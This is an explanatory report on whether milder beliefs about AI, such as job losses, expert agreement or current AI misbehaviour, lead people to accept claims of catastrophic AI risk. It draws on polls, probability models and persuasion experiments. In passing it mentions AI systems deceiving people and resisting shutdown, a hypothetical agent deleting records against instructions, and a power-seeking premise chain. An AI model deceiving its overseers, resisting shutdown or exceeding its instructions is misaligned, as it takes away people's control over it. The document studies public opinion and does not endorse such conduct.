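# Do intermediate beliefs act as gateways to accepting catastrophic AI risk claims?

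## The claims in question and what a gateway would look like

In research on persuasion, a gateway belief is one that makes people who accept it more likely to accept another, usually stronger, belief. The best-known example comes from climate communication, where psychologists proposed that people who learn how widely scientists agree go on to accept more about climate change itself. Some campaigners who think artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe similarly advise starting with the harms it already does, because they expect people who accept those to accept the larger claim more easily. They may be right, but the milder belief could also have no effect on the stronger one, or even make it harder to accept, since someone newly worried about jobs may have less attention left for extinction.

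### The core claim

The best-known wording of the catastrophic claim is a single sentence in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023): "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

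Read literally, the sentence is advice about priorities. It assumes the risk exists but gives no probability, date or mechanism, so a person could sign it while thinking extinction quite unlikely. The core claim is a slightly broader version of that factual assumption, that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. "Could" covers a wide range of probabilities. When the research organization Rethink Priorities asked Americans in an earlier survey how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% and the median about 15%. Whether someone who answers 1% counts as accepting the core claim depends on how the pollster phrases the question.

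The statement also came with a short preamble, quoted in the German broadcaster DW's report *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The preamble acknowledges a wide range of urgent risks from AI, then describes concerns about the most severe ones as difficult to voice. The organizers wanted to make the core claim easier to voice, so they stated it directly, without a milder claim before it.

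### Five kinds of intermediate belief

An intermediate belief is a milder or adjacent claim about AI that a person can accept without accepting the core claim. Five kinds come up often.

The most familiar beliefs are about present harms, such as AI taking jobs, hurting children and spreading misinformation. Saad (2026) reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, published by the polling company Gallup, that 27% of US workers worried technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. People are much more pessimistic about jobs nationwide than about their own. In a Bentley University and Gallup poll covered by the news site Semafor, nearly eight in ten US adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade.

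Beliefs about future capability concern what AI will be able to do, not whether that is bad. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults, 67% expected someone to develop "superhuman" AI, which the pollsters described as systems well beyond the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Beliefs about expert worry are beliefs about what other people believe. Researchers call a person's estimate of the share of experts who agree on a claim "perceived consensus". The 2023 statement works partly through beliefs about experts, since readers unmoved by its text may still be struck by who signed it.

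A fourth kind is the belief that AI systems already misbehave, for instance by deceiving people or resisting shutdown. Fewer people are aware of this. Just under half of Bryson Gillette's respondents correctly judged that AI can already deceive humans, and fewer still knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

The last candidate is the belief that AI needs regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of respondents thought the government had done too little. This belief is an awkward candidate for a gateway because it is a conclusion about policy, and a person may reach it after accepting the core claim as easily as before.

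### What Americans think in late 2026

When pollsters ask about AI, most Americans express worry. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, presented an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and the same share wanted it to prioritize protecting workers.

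Wording changes these numbers. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys based on random samples, leaving out the many polls that anyone can sign up for. When a question offers a middle answer, many people choose it (37% in one case), but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

The closest recent measure of belief in the core claim is in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30. It found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned about the possibility that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes the combined 73% to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists. That reads a bit too much into the answers, because someone can be somewhat concerned about a possibility they think is remote. Respondents may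 also be concerned about people misusing AI rather than AI slipping out of control. When asked to choose, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents.

The figure is much lower when the question is stricter. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discussed a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran in May and June. In that poll, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Of all voters polled, 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

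Even fewer people bring up worry about AI unprompted. Every month Gallup (2026) asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. From January to July 2026, the category for advances in computers and technology never got above 1%, even though many respondents named more than one problem. Gallup has no separate category for AI. The interviews also took place before the public warnings about rogue AI agents that preceded Quinnipiac's September poll, so the figure may have risen since, though it would have to rise a great deal to approach 73%.

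An older British comparison suggests why the two measures diverge. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and estimated that 9% of the public would mention AI. The year before, about 17% picked AI from a list offered by the pollster YouGov. Climate change went the other way, with 58% in free answers and 38% from the list. Rethink Priorities guesses that people may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone mentions it, and then find it plausible, or that they may think of it but not say so for fear of looking silly. The second guess fits the 2023 preamble's concern that the severe risks are hard to voice.

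The distinction matters for measuring gateways because a message could easily make people more likely to agree with the core claim when asked, but no more likely, or even less likely, to mention the worry unprompted.

### Three possible results, and one correlation that fits them all

A gateway effect occurs when accepting an intermediate belief makes a person more likely to accept the core claim. Displacement occurs when it makes them less likely to accept the core claim or leads them to pay less attention to it. Accepting the intermediate belief may also have no effect on either.

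Intermediate beliefs about AI and beliefs about catastrophic risk tend to go together in surveys. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 survey in which the group Clearer Thinking asked 403 people in the United States to rate 16 concerns about AI, from job losses and misinformation to superintelligence. Every concern correlated positively with every other, at 0.48 on average (where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one), and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. People seem to have a general level of worry about AI that affects all their answers, so these correlations alone don't show that one belief leads to another.

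A gateway would produce that pattern, but so would general distrust of technology, by raising both beliefs separately. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half distrust new technology. In the distrustful half, 80% accept that AI threatens jobs and 60% accept the core claim. In the trusting half, the figures are 40% and 20%. Within each half, the two beliefs are unrelated. Among the 600 people who accept the jobs claim, 280 (47%) also accept the core claim. Among the 400 who reject it, 120 (30%) accept the core claim. A pollster would find a 17-point gap even though neither belief influences the other.

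The same arithmetic can hide displacement. Suppose accepting the jobs claim lowers acceptance of the core claim by five points in each half, to 55% among the distrustful and 15% among the trusting. People who accept the jobs claim would still accept the core claim more often than those who don't, 42% to 30%, so the correlation would be positive even though the causal effect is negative.

This problem also appears in real surveys, though less clearly. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how much they knew about what AI can already do, including its capacity to deceive. Of those with high scores, 79% thought potential extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. This looks like a gateway from knowledge of current systems to the core claim, but the high scorers were also older and better educated, and they were more likely to endorse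 almost every other reason listed, including some for building it. For example, 71% of high scorers thought creating abundance was a good reason to build it, compared with 54% of low scorers. Part of the gap may come from low scorers having fewer firm opinions of any kind.

Trends over time are no better evidence of a gateway. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has hardly changed since. By contrast, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with that worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest figures, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45%. Something in politics or the news could have made liberals more worried about several AI risks at once, without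 any one worry leading to another.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

Random assignment deals with the distrust problem. Researchers randomly assign one group to read a message supporting an intermediate belief, such as an article about AI and jobs that never mentions extinction, and another group to read something unrelated. Because the assignment is random, the groups start out with the same average levels of distrust, education and everything else.

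The researchers then check whether the message moved the intermediate belief. Without this check, a null result is nearly uninformative, because a message that convinces nobody about jobs cannot show whether being convinced would lead people to accept catastrophic risk claims. Such messages are common. In the Clearer Thinking study, Travis M. compared people who saw a one-sentence definition of each concern with people who also read a longer description with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher with the longer version on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

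Finally, the researchers measure belief in the core claim in both groups, preferably after a delay and with an open question about AI before any question that mentions extinction. Suppose the message raised the intermediate belief. If the group that read it then believes the core claim more than the other group does, that is evidence for a gateway, though another part of the message could have caused the difference. If it believes the core claim less, that is evidence for displacement. In a variant closer to what campaigners have in mind, both groups read the same argument for the core claim at the end, and the researchers test whether the milder message made people more receptive to it.

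### Total and indirect effects

Two quantities come out of such an experiment. The total effect is the difference the randomly assigned message makes to the final outcome, by whatever route. The indirect effect is the part of that difference that passes through the measured intermediate belief. Researchers calculate it as a × b, where a is the message's effect on the intermediate belief and b is that belief's effect on the core claim. Whatever reaches the core claim by other routes is the direct effect, so:

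total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

To compare studies with different answer scales, researchers express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers vary within a group. If a message raises the belief that AI threatens jobs by 0.3 SD, and each additional SD of that belief raises acceptance of the core claim by 0.3 SD, the message's indirect effect is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 SD. If 27% of people initially called extinction likely, as in the poll Jain discussed, a shift of that size would raise the figure to about 30%, assuming underlying opinions follow a bell curve.

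Detecting an effect this small takes a large sample. With n people in each group, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of √(2/n) in SD units. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, that difference must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80%). Each group therefore needs n = 2 × 2.8² / d², or about 15.7/d², where d is the size of the effect. For d = 0.09, that is a little over 1,900 people per group, or nearly 3,900 in all. If b were 0.1, the indirect effect would drop to 0.03 SD and each group would need more than 17,000 people. The Clearer Thinking experiment, with about 200 people per group, could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.28 SD or more.

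Those numbers apply if the researchers compare the two groups on the core claim itself and the indirect effect is the whole of the total effect. Testing a and b separately and multiplying them can give a significant result with far fewer people, around 175 per group if both are 0.3. But random assignment doesn't protect the estimate of b, because it determines only who reads the message, not who comes to believe it, so distrust of technology can bias that estimate again. Suppose two AI worries correlate at 0.48, the average in the Clearer Thinking data, purely because the same people are prone to both. A message with an a of 0.3 would then seem to have an indirect effect of about 0.14 SD on the core claim, when its real effect through that belief was zero. Measuring both beliefs before and after the message helps, because stable traits such as distrust mostly drop out of the change. It does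 not help with anything that shifts both beliefs during the study, such as a message that leaves people in a gloomy mood.

The total effect does not have this weakness, and it is also the number that matters when choosing which message to send. But it can hide a gateway. An article about layoffs might raise acceptance of the core claim by 0.09 SD through the jobs belief, and lower it by the same amount by making extinction seem like a distraction from layoffs. The jobs belief would then be a real gateway, even though the article had no net effect on acceptance of the core claim.

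## How far accepting a premise should move the conclusion

An intermediate belief can serve as a premise in an argument for the core claim. Someone who comes to accept the premise then has a reason to think the core claim more likely, and probability theory can be used to calculate how much more likely. The result is a rough estimate of b, the effect of the intermediate belief on the core claim, for a person who reasons consistently. For a belief like "AI threatens jobs", b may well be tiny.

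### The formula

Let A be the intermediate belief and C the core claim. A person's probability for C is an average over two cases, one in which A is true and one in which it is false. This is the law of total probability:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C|A) + [1 − P(A)] × P(C|not A)

Here P(C|A) means the probability of C if A is true. Suppose an article changes someone's P(A) and leaves the two conditional probabilities alone. Subtracting the old P(C) from the new one gives:

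ΔP(C) = ΔP(A) × [P(C|A) − P(C|not A)]

Accepting a premise A should make a reader much more confident in a conclusion C only if C is much more likely when A is true than when A is false. Otherwise, even an extremely convincing article about A should barely change the reader's confidence in C.

Two examples with invented numbers show the difference. In the first, a reader thinks the core claim has a 20% chance of being true if AI surpasses humans and a 2% chance if it doesn't. An article raises the reader's probability that AI will surpass humans from 0.5 to 0.8. The reader's probability for the core claim then rises from 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.110 to 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.164, a gain of 5.4 percentage points.

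Another reader's confidence that AI will eliminate jobs also rises from 0.5 to 0.8. This reader sees job losses as a weak sign that AI is becoming powerful, and gives the core claim a probability of 0.12 if they happen and 0.09 if they don't. The probability of the core claim therefore rises from 0.105 to 0.114, less than one percentage point.

The formula also implies that strengthening a premise has little effect on people who already hold it. If the first reader had started at 0.9 on AI surpassing humans, becoming certain would have raised their belief in the conclusion by only 0.1 × 0.18, or 1.8 percentage points. Nearly eight in ten US adults already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so a campaign built on that belief has few people left to convince and would gain little from each.

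All this assumes that the conditional probabilities do not change. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule for updating on uncertain evidence requires the same assumption, which Zhao and Osherson call "invariance" and test on people in *Updating beliefs in light of uncertain evidence*. A persuasive article could easily violate it. If the article describes companies handing whole departments to autonomous agents, the reader may imagine a more alarming kind of job loss, which would raise P(C|A) as well as P(A). The probability of the core claim would then rise more than the formula predicts, but the extra increase would come from the article's content, not from accepting that AI eliminates jobs.

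### A chain of premises

Arguments for the core claim usually need several premises to be true. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a well-known report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, breaks the argument into six premises. The first is that it will become feasible to build AI that is very capable and able to plan, and the last is that humanity's loss of power to such AI would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, then multiplies the probabilities.

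A shorter, invented chain has four premises: someone builds AI that surpasses humans, it has goals its developers did not intend, it seeks power to achieve them, and people fail to stop it. If each premise has a probability of 0.5, the conclusion has a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. Increasing one premise to 0.8 raises that to only 0.10.

| Premises raised from 0.5 to 0.8 | Probability of the conclusion | Gain from the latest premise |
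|---|---|---|
| None | 0.063 | – |
| One | 0.100 | 0.038 |
| Two | 0.160 | 0.060 |
| Three | 0.256 | 0.096 |
| Four | 0.410 | 0.154 |

The gains grow because the probability of the conclusion is the product of the premises' probabilities. A good argument for the second premise raises belief in the conclusion by 6 points for someone who has already become more confident in the first, and by a little under 4 for someone who hasn't. This is a version of what campaigners hope for, since the early premise does little alone but increases the effect of the later argument. The advantage is only about 2 points here, though, and it disappears if researchers measure proportional change, because every step multiplies belief in the conclusion by 1.6.

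The effect of a campaign also depends on which premise it targets. Moving a doubtful premise from 0.1 to 0.4 quadruples the probability of the conclusion, while moving a popular one from 0.9 to 1 raises it by about a tenth. A campaign that starts with the premises people find easiest to accept will tend to work on those that can raise the conclusion's probability the least.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the core claim is false if any premise is false. Many people would disagree, since they can imagine people using advanced AI to cause extinction even if the AI has no goals of its own. For them, the product is a minimum, to which they would add the chance of catastrophe by other routes.

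### When a milder belief counts against the core claim

Accepting a milder belief can also reasonably lower the probability a person gives the core claim. This usually happens when an event has two possible explanations. *Belief formation, organization, and change* (Wyer and Albarracin, 2005), a review of the psychology of belief, gives the example of a man who speaks in favor of abortion. Listeners would normally infer that he supports it, but they should be less sure if they learn that someone is paying him to say so.

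Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's records against instructions. This may have happened because AI agents in general are hard to control, or because this company was careless. A reader starts with a 30% probability for each explanation (the numbers are again invented), treats them as independent, and assumes that the incident happens if and only if at least one is true. The chance of an incident is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, so learning of it raises the probability that agents are hard to control from 0.30 to 0.30/0.51, or about 0.59. If the reader then learns that the company was careless, that fully explains the incident, and the probability drops back to 0.30.

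If this reader gives the core claim a 20% probability when agents are hard to control and 2% when they aren't, news of the incident raises the claim's overall probability from 7.4% to 12.6%. It falls back to 7.4% once the reader blames the company, because they believe that careless companies cause AI accidents. An article that reported the incident and blamed the company in the same paragraph would leave the probability at 7.4%.

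Accepting the milder belief should lower confidence in the core claim below its starting point only if the milder belief is a reason to doubt the core claim. Some people do treat present harms as a competing account of where the danger lies. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One named the idea that the risk "stems from rogue AI, and not slow structural harms to society". Someone who thinks like this could become more worried about misinformation and inequality and less worried about losing control of AI without contradicting themselves.

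### Whether people reason this way

In 1960 the psychologist William McGuire tested how much persuading people of an argument's premises changes their belief in its conclusion. Participants rated how probable they found various statements, some of which followed logically from others. A week later they read messages supporting some of the premises, then rated all the statements again immediately and after another week. McGuire treated a conclusion's probability as the product of its premises' probabilities and calculated how much the conclusion ratings should have changed. Immediately after the messages, they had changed only about half that much. A week later, the conclusion ratings were in line with the premise ratings.

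McGuire's explanation was that a new belief takes time to affect related ones. If that is right, an experiment that measures the core claim five minutes after an article about jobs could miss a real gateway. But people can also become consistent again by drifting back toward their old view of the premise, so consistency after a week doesn't by itself show that their belief in the conclusion changed to fit the new premise.

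McGuire's product leaves out the possibility that the conclusion is true for some other reason. Robert Wyer, another psychologist, added the missing term, which turns the product into the total probability formula above. In *Quantitative prediction of belief and opinion change* (1970), Wyer gave 49 undergraduates nine hypothetical situations, each described in two parts. The first part made an event A seem unlikely, and the second made it seem more likely. After each part, the students estimated the probabilities of A and of a related event B. The formula accurately predicted both their estimates for B and how much those estimates changed, and it did better than McGuire's model.

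In *Functional measurement methodology applied to a subjective probability model of cognitive functioning*, Wyer varied the parts of the formula separately. Fifty-four undergraduates judged how likely a person was to have an attribute, given how common a gene was and how often the attribute went with it. The effect of the gene's frequency depended on how closely the students tied the attribute to the gene, as expected if people in effect multiply the two. Across studies of this kind, including some about real-world events, Wyer and Albarracin put the formula's typical error at about 0.05 on a probability scale from 0 to 1.

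An error of 0.05 is impressive for a formula with no parameters fitted to the data, but it is as large as the gain in the example about AI surpassing humans and more than five times the gain in the example about jobs. The students also had unusual help, because in the hypothetical situations the researchers described how the two events were related and then asked for all the relevant probabilities together.

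Asking people about related beliefs can make those beliefs more consistent, which McGuire called the "Socratic effect". Rosen and Wyer had people report logically related beliefs in two sessions a week apart, and the second set fitted the formula better, as if people had noticed the inconsistencies and fixed them. Henninger and Wyer later found this improvement only when the first questionnaire asked about the conclusion before the premises. When the premises came first, the answers were already consistent in the first session. A survey that asks about AI's capabilities and then about extinction may therefore create some of the consistency it measures.

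People who aren't filling in a questionnaire may never connect a premise to its conclusion. In a 1984 experiment by Wyer and Hartwick, participants read a shuffled list of statements that included a cause (trucks with heavy cargo destroy highway paving) and its consequence (the weight limit on cargo may be lowered). Some then judged how likely a statement was, and others judged how desirable it was. A few days later, participants tended to recall the two statements together if they had judged how likely the consequence was or how desirable the cause was, but not if they had judged how likely the cause was. People seem to look for causes when they consider whether something is true, and for consequences when they consider whether it is good or bad. If the same holds for AI, a debate about whether machines will surpass humans might not lead people to think about what would happen next, but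 a debate about whether that would be a good thing might.

### Larger experiments on political beliefs

Political scientists have since looked for the same effect in much larger samples and mostly failed to find it. They call it "dynamic constraint", meaning that a change in one opinion causes a change in a related one. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) randomly assigned Americans to read one of four libertarian opinion pieces, on rail funding, a flat tax, veterans' health care or Wall Street, or to read none. The more than 7,700 participants came from two samples of the public and one of political and financial professionals. The pieces moved opinion on their own topics by 0.22 to 0.42 SD. Averaged over all three samples, the effect on the other topics was 1.4% as large (95% confidence interval −8% to 6%).

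This is a precise null result for a weak kind of connection. The pieces shared a general distrust of government, but coming to favor a flat tax doesn't require anyone to change their mind about veterans' health care. P(C|A) is therefore close to P(C|not A), so the formula also predicts almost no movement.

Coppock and Green also repeated an experiment that comes closer to testing a premise and a conclusion. In the original, the political scientists Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White changed the scale of a graph so that the rise in US income inequality looked either dramatic or slight. In both studies, the dramatic version raised belief that inequality had grown, by about 25 percentage points. This should have reduced belief that the economic system is fair, which fell by 0.18 SD in the original and 0.07 SD in the repeat, though neither fall was statistically significant. Weighting the two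 results by their precision gives a fall of about 0.10 SD, just short of significance. A small effect on the conclusion is therefore quite possible, but it would be very small compared with the change in the premise.

Perhaps people would update the second belief if someone pointed out the connection. Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, proposed that searching one's own beliefs for inconsistencies takes effort. In this model a person revises a second belief only if

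λ × (difference between the two beliefs)² > c × k

where λ is how much inconsistency bothers them, k is the effort of searching, and c is a number up to 1 that gets smaller when someone supplies a hint. Keskintürk showed 2,414 Americans information about either income inequality or social mobility, and told some of them that experts think the two may be linked. The information changed beliefs about its own topic, but beliefs about the other topic did not change detectably, even with the hint. With the hint the estimates did lean in the expected direction, but they were very imprecise. The hint was also rather vague. It is a long way from an argument that spells out why one belief supports the other.

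Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022) got the opposite result in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*. In two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each, they measured many political attitudes to map which ones went together, then tried to change one, such as an attitude to banking or crime. Other attitudes also changed, and those closer to the target on the map typically changed more.

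AI worries look close together by this standard. They correlated at 0.48 on average in the Clearer Thinking survey, while opinions on different topics in Coppock and Green's samples correlated at between 0.00 and 0.22. But changing one attitude does not always change others close to it. Coppock and Green also made people more accepting of employers refusing to hire gay men and lesbians by mentioning religious convictions in the question. Attitudes to same-sex marriage and school prayer did not change, although the three attitudes correlated with one another at between 0.3 and 0.7.

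### Which premise separates worried experts from unworried ones

In AI, the premise that seems to divide people is whether the systems will act on their own, more than how capable they will be. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other cluster saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

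The formula suggests why learning about AI progress might not move someone in the first cluster, who sees a more capable AI as just a better tool. If they give the core claim a 3% chance when AI surpasses humans and 2% when it doesn't (invented numbers again), raising their probability of superhuman AI from 0.5 to 0.8 raises their probability of the core claim by only 0.3 percentage points. The belief that AI systems already deceive people or resist shutdown looks like a more promising gateway for this group, since it bears on the premise they reject.

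Field also found that the experts least familiar with safety concepts were the least concerned. Among respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it fairly well or better.) Among experts who knew "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

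The correlations Field reports are too weak to give much support to the suggestion that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Familiarity with the three safety concepts in the analysis correlated at between −0.10 and −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, so even the strongest link accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Familiarity had almost no correlation with the view that researchers should be concerned about those risks. The influence could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. And about one in ten respondents worked in AI safety, most of them recruited through a safety fellowship, and their answers alone could produce a weak correlation.

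The survey included a small experiment that could have helped answer this question. Field randomly assigned respondents to read a passage from one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention extinction, and asked for their beliefs before and after. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per passage. Comparing two groups of that size reliably detects only differences of around 0.85 standard deviations or more, although using each person's earlier answers makes the comparison somewhat more sensitive.

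### Expecting powerful AI without fearing it

Many people also accept the premise about capability without accepting the conclusion. Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults in April 2023 and estimated that 67% thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people. Yet 72% worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects, and only 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years. Even if all of that 22% also expected AI to surpass people, two-thirds of those who accepted the premise did not accept the conclusion.

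Other answers in the poll also suggest that expecting powerful AI does little to worry people. Worry was most strongly associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good, less strongly with expecting extinction, and least with expecting AI to surpass human intelligence. Women were more doubtful than men that AI would surpass people, but they were more supportive of a pause in AI research.

Since then, concern has risen much more clearly than the expectation of powerful AI. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, the share expecting someone to develop superhuman AI was again 67%, though the question was different. YouGov found in spring 2023 that 46% were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with the 73% in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll. Quinnipiac's wording is broader, so some of that increase may not be real. If most of it is real, something other than growing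 belief in superhuman AI probably caused it. One possible cause is the public warnings about rogue agents shortly before the poll.

People who expect powerful AI are now more likely to say they are concerned about it when a pollster asks. But the gap between expectation and concern remains wide on measures closer to everyday worry. Few voters rank AI among their top issues, and hardly anyone names it unprompted as the country's main problem.

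## Perceived expert agreement as a gateway in climate research

People often accept a claim without working through its premises, because they think experts have already done so. Climate researchers have tested this shortcut in dozens of experiments, using perceived consensus among climate scientists as the intermediate belief. About 97% of those scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, but in 2014 only 12% of Americans put the share at 90% or higher, so most people could have raised their estimates considerably.

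### How the model works

*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) sets out the gateway belief model. In this model, people who read a message such as "97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening" raise their estimate of the consensus. Because they treat expert agreement as a sign that the experts are right, they become more confident that climate change is happening and that humans are causing it, and they worry about it more. Their stronger beliefs and greater worry then lead them to support more action.

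The model also implies that the message should affect personal beliefs only by changing perceived consensus, and that perceived consensus should affect support for action only by changing beliefs and worry. If so, the effects should get smaller at each step, since only a fraction of each change carries over to the next.

### The 2015 experiment

Van der Linden and colleagues tested the model on 1,104 Americans from an online panel. Participants estimated the scientific consensus, then rated on scales from 0 to 100 how strongly they believed climate change was happening, how much of it humans caused, how worried they were, and whether people should do more or less about it. Most then saw one of ten versions of the 97% message, including plain text, a pie chart and metaphors, while a control group read unrelated news. Everyone then answered the same questions again.

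The researchers pooled the ten versions and fitted a structural equation model, which is a set of regressions estimated together, to the changes in people's answers. It gave these sizes for the links:

| Link | Size, in points |
|---|---|
| Message → perceived consensus | 12.8 |
| Perceived consensus → belief that climate change is happening | 0.12 per point |
| Perceived consensus → belief that humans cause it | 0.15 per point |
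| Perceived consensus → worry | 0.07 per point |
| Belief that it is happening → worry | 0.07 per point |
| Belief that humans cause it → worry | 0.13 per point |
| Belief that it is happening → support for action | 0.08 per point |
| Belief that humans cause it → support for action | 0.08 per point |
| Worry → support for action | 0.19 per point |

The effect shrinks quickly along the chain. A 12.8-point rise in perceived consensus implies a rise of 12.8 × 0.12 = 1.5 points in the belief that climate change is happening and 12.8 × 0.15 = 1.9 points in the belief that humans cause it. Worry rises by 12.8 × 0.07 points directly and by 1.5 × 0.07 + 1.9 × 0.13 points through the two beliefs, or about 1.25 points in total. Support for action then rises by 1.5 × 0.08 + 1.9 × 0.08 + 1.25 × 0.19, or about half a point on a 100-point scale.

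### Kahan's reanalysis and the reply

Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, reanalyzed the published data in his 2017 paper *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*. He pointed out that the original paper compared the message and control groups only on perceived consensus. For every other question, it reported before-and-after averages that combined the two groups, so readers could not see how much of the change would have happened without the message.

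Kahan made the missing comparisons between people who saw the message and the control group. Belief that climate change is happening rose 2.5 points more among those who saw the message, and support for action rose 2.1 points more, but neither difference was statistically significant. The differences for human causation (3.9 points) and worry (2.8 points) were significant, but whether people saw the message explained less than 1% of the variation in either. The human causation result is also hard to interpret because people were told to assume that climate change was happening, so someone who rejected climate change altogether could give a higher answer while still believing it wasn't happening.

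Kahan also objected to the statistical model, which linked the message only to perceived consensus. All the later links were correlations across the whole sample, including the control group, who had read about Star Wars. If someone in that group happened to give higher answers about both consensus and worry the second time, this would strengthen the estimated link between the two. Kahan used simulated data to argue that the model would look much the same whether or not the message had affected anyone's beliefs.

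The original researchers, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, replied in the same journal with *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* They argued that an indirect effect can be real even when the total effect is too small to detect, which is common when the outcome is several steps away from the message. They said they had originally included direct links from the message to every belief, but removed them because they were close to zero once perceived consensus was in the model. They also attributed the nonsignificant results to the unequal group sizes, with 989 people seeing a message and only 115 in the control group. A test based on medians instead of averages found a difference in support for action, with 40% of the message group changing by more than the median amount, compared with 21% of the control group.

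The two sides agree about most of the numbers, but the experiment was too small to settle whether the message affected support. Kahan's estimate of 2.1 points has a standard error of about 1.3, so the plausible range runs from roughly −0.5 to 4.7 points. That range includes both zero and the half-point effect that the gateway model implies. With only 115 people in the control group, the researchers could reliably detect only effects of about 3.7 points or more, seven times what their model predicts. The averages did not show an effect on support, as Kahan said, but he was wrong to treat this as a sign that the message had no consequences.

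### Larger experiments

In *The Gateway Belief Model*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019) ran the experiment again with 6,301 Americans, divided almost equally between the message and a word-sorting task. To disguise the purpose, they mixed the climate questions with others about drunk driving and the Apple Watch, and told participants that a computer had picked the message at random from a large database. Perceived consensus rose by 16.8 points in the message group and 0.6 points in the control group. On scales from 1 to 7, the message raised belief in human causation by 0.20 points more than the control task did, belief that warming is happening by 0.13, worry by 0.10 and support for action by 0.08.

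All these differences were statistically significant, so the message had a total effect on support for action. The results also show why Kahan wanted a separate control group. Worry rose by 0.28 points among people who saw the message and by 0.18 among those who sorted words, so nearly two-thirds of the apparent effect on worry had nothing to do with the message.

Van der Linden and colleagues reported an effect of 0.88 SD on perceived consensus and effects of 0.09 to 0.23 SD on the other outcomes. They divided by the standard deviation of the changes in people's answers, which are much smaller than the differences between people. Most experiments divide by the standard deviation of the answers themselves, which gives smaller effects here, especially on personal beliefs.

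Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in 27 countries, reported in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. They recruited 10,527 people, largely through social media, and compared answers given after a consensus message with answers given after a control message.

| Outcome | 2019, in SDs of change | 2019, in SDs of answers | 27 countries, in SDs of answers |
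|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Measured in the same units, the effects on beliefs and worry were very similar in the two experiments. Perceived consensus rose less in the 27 countries, probably because participants there, two-thirds of whom had degrees, already put the consensus at 85% on average. In a group split evenly on whether humans are causing climate change, a shift of 0.12 SD would raise the share who say yes to about 55%. In a group split evenly on support for action, a shift of 0.05 SD would raise the share in favor to 52%.

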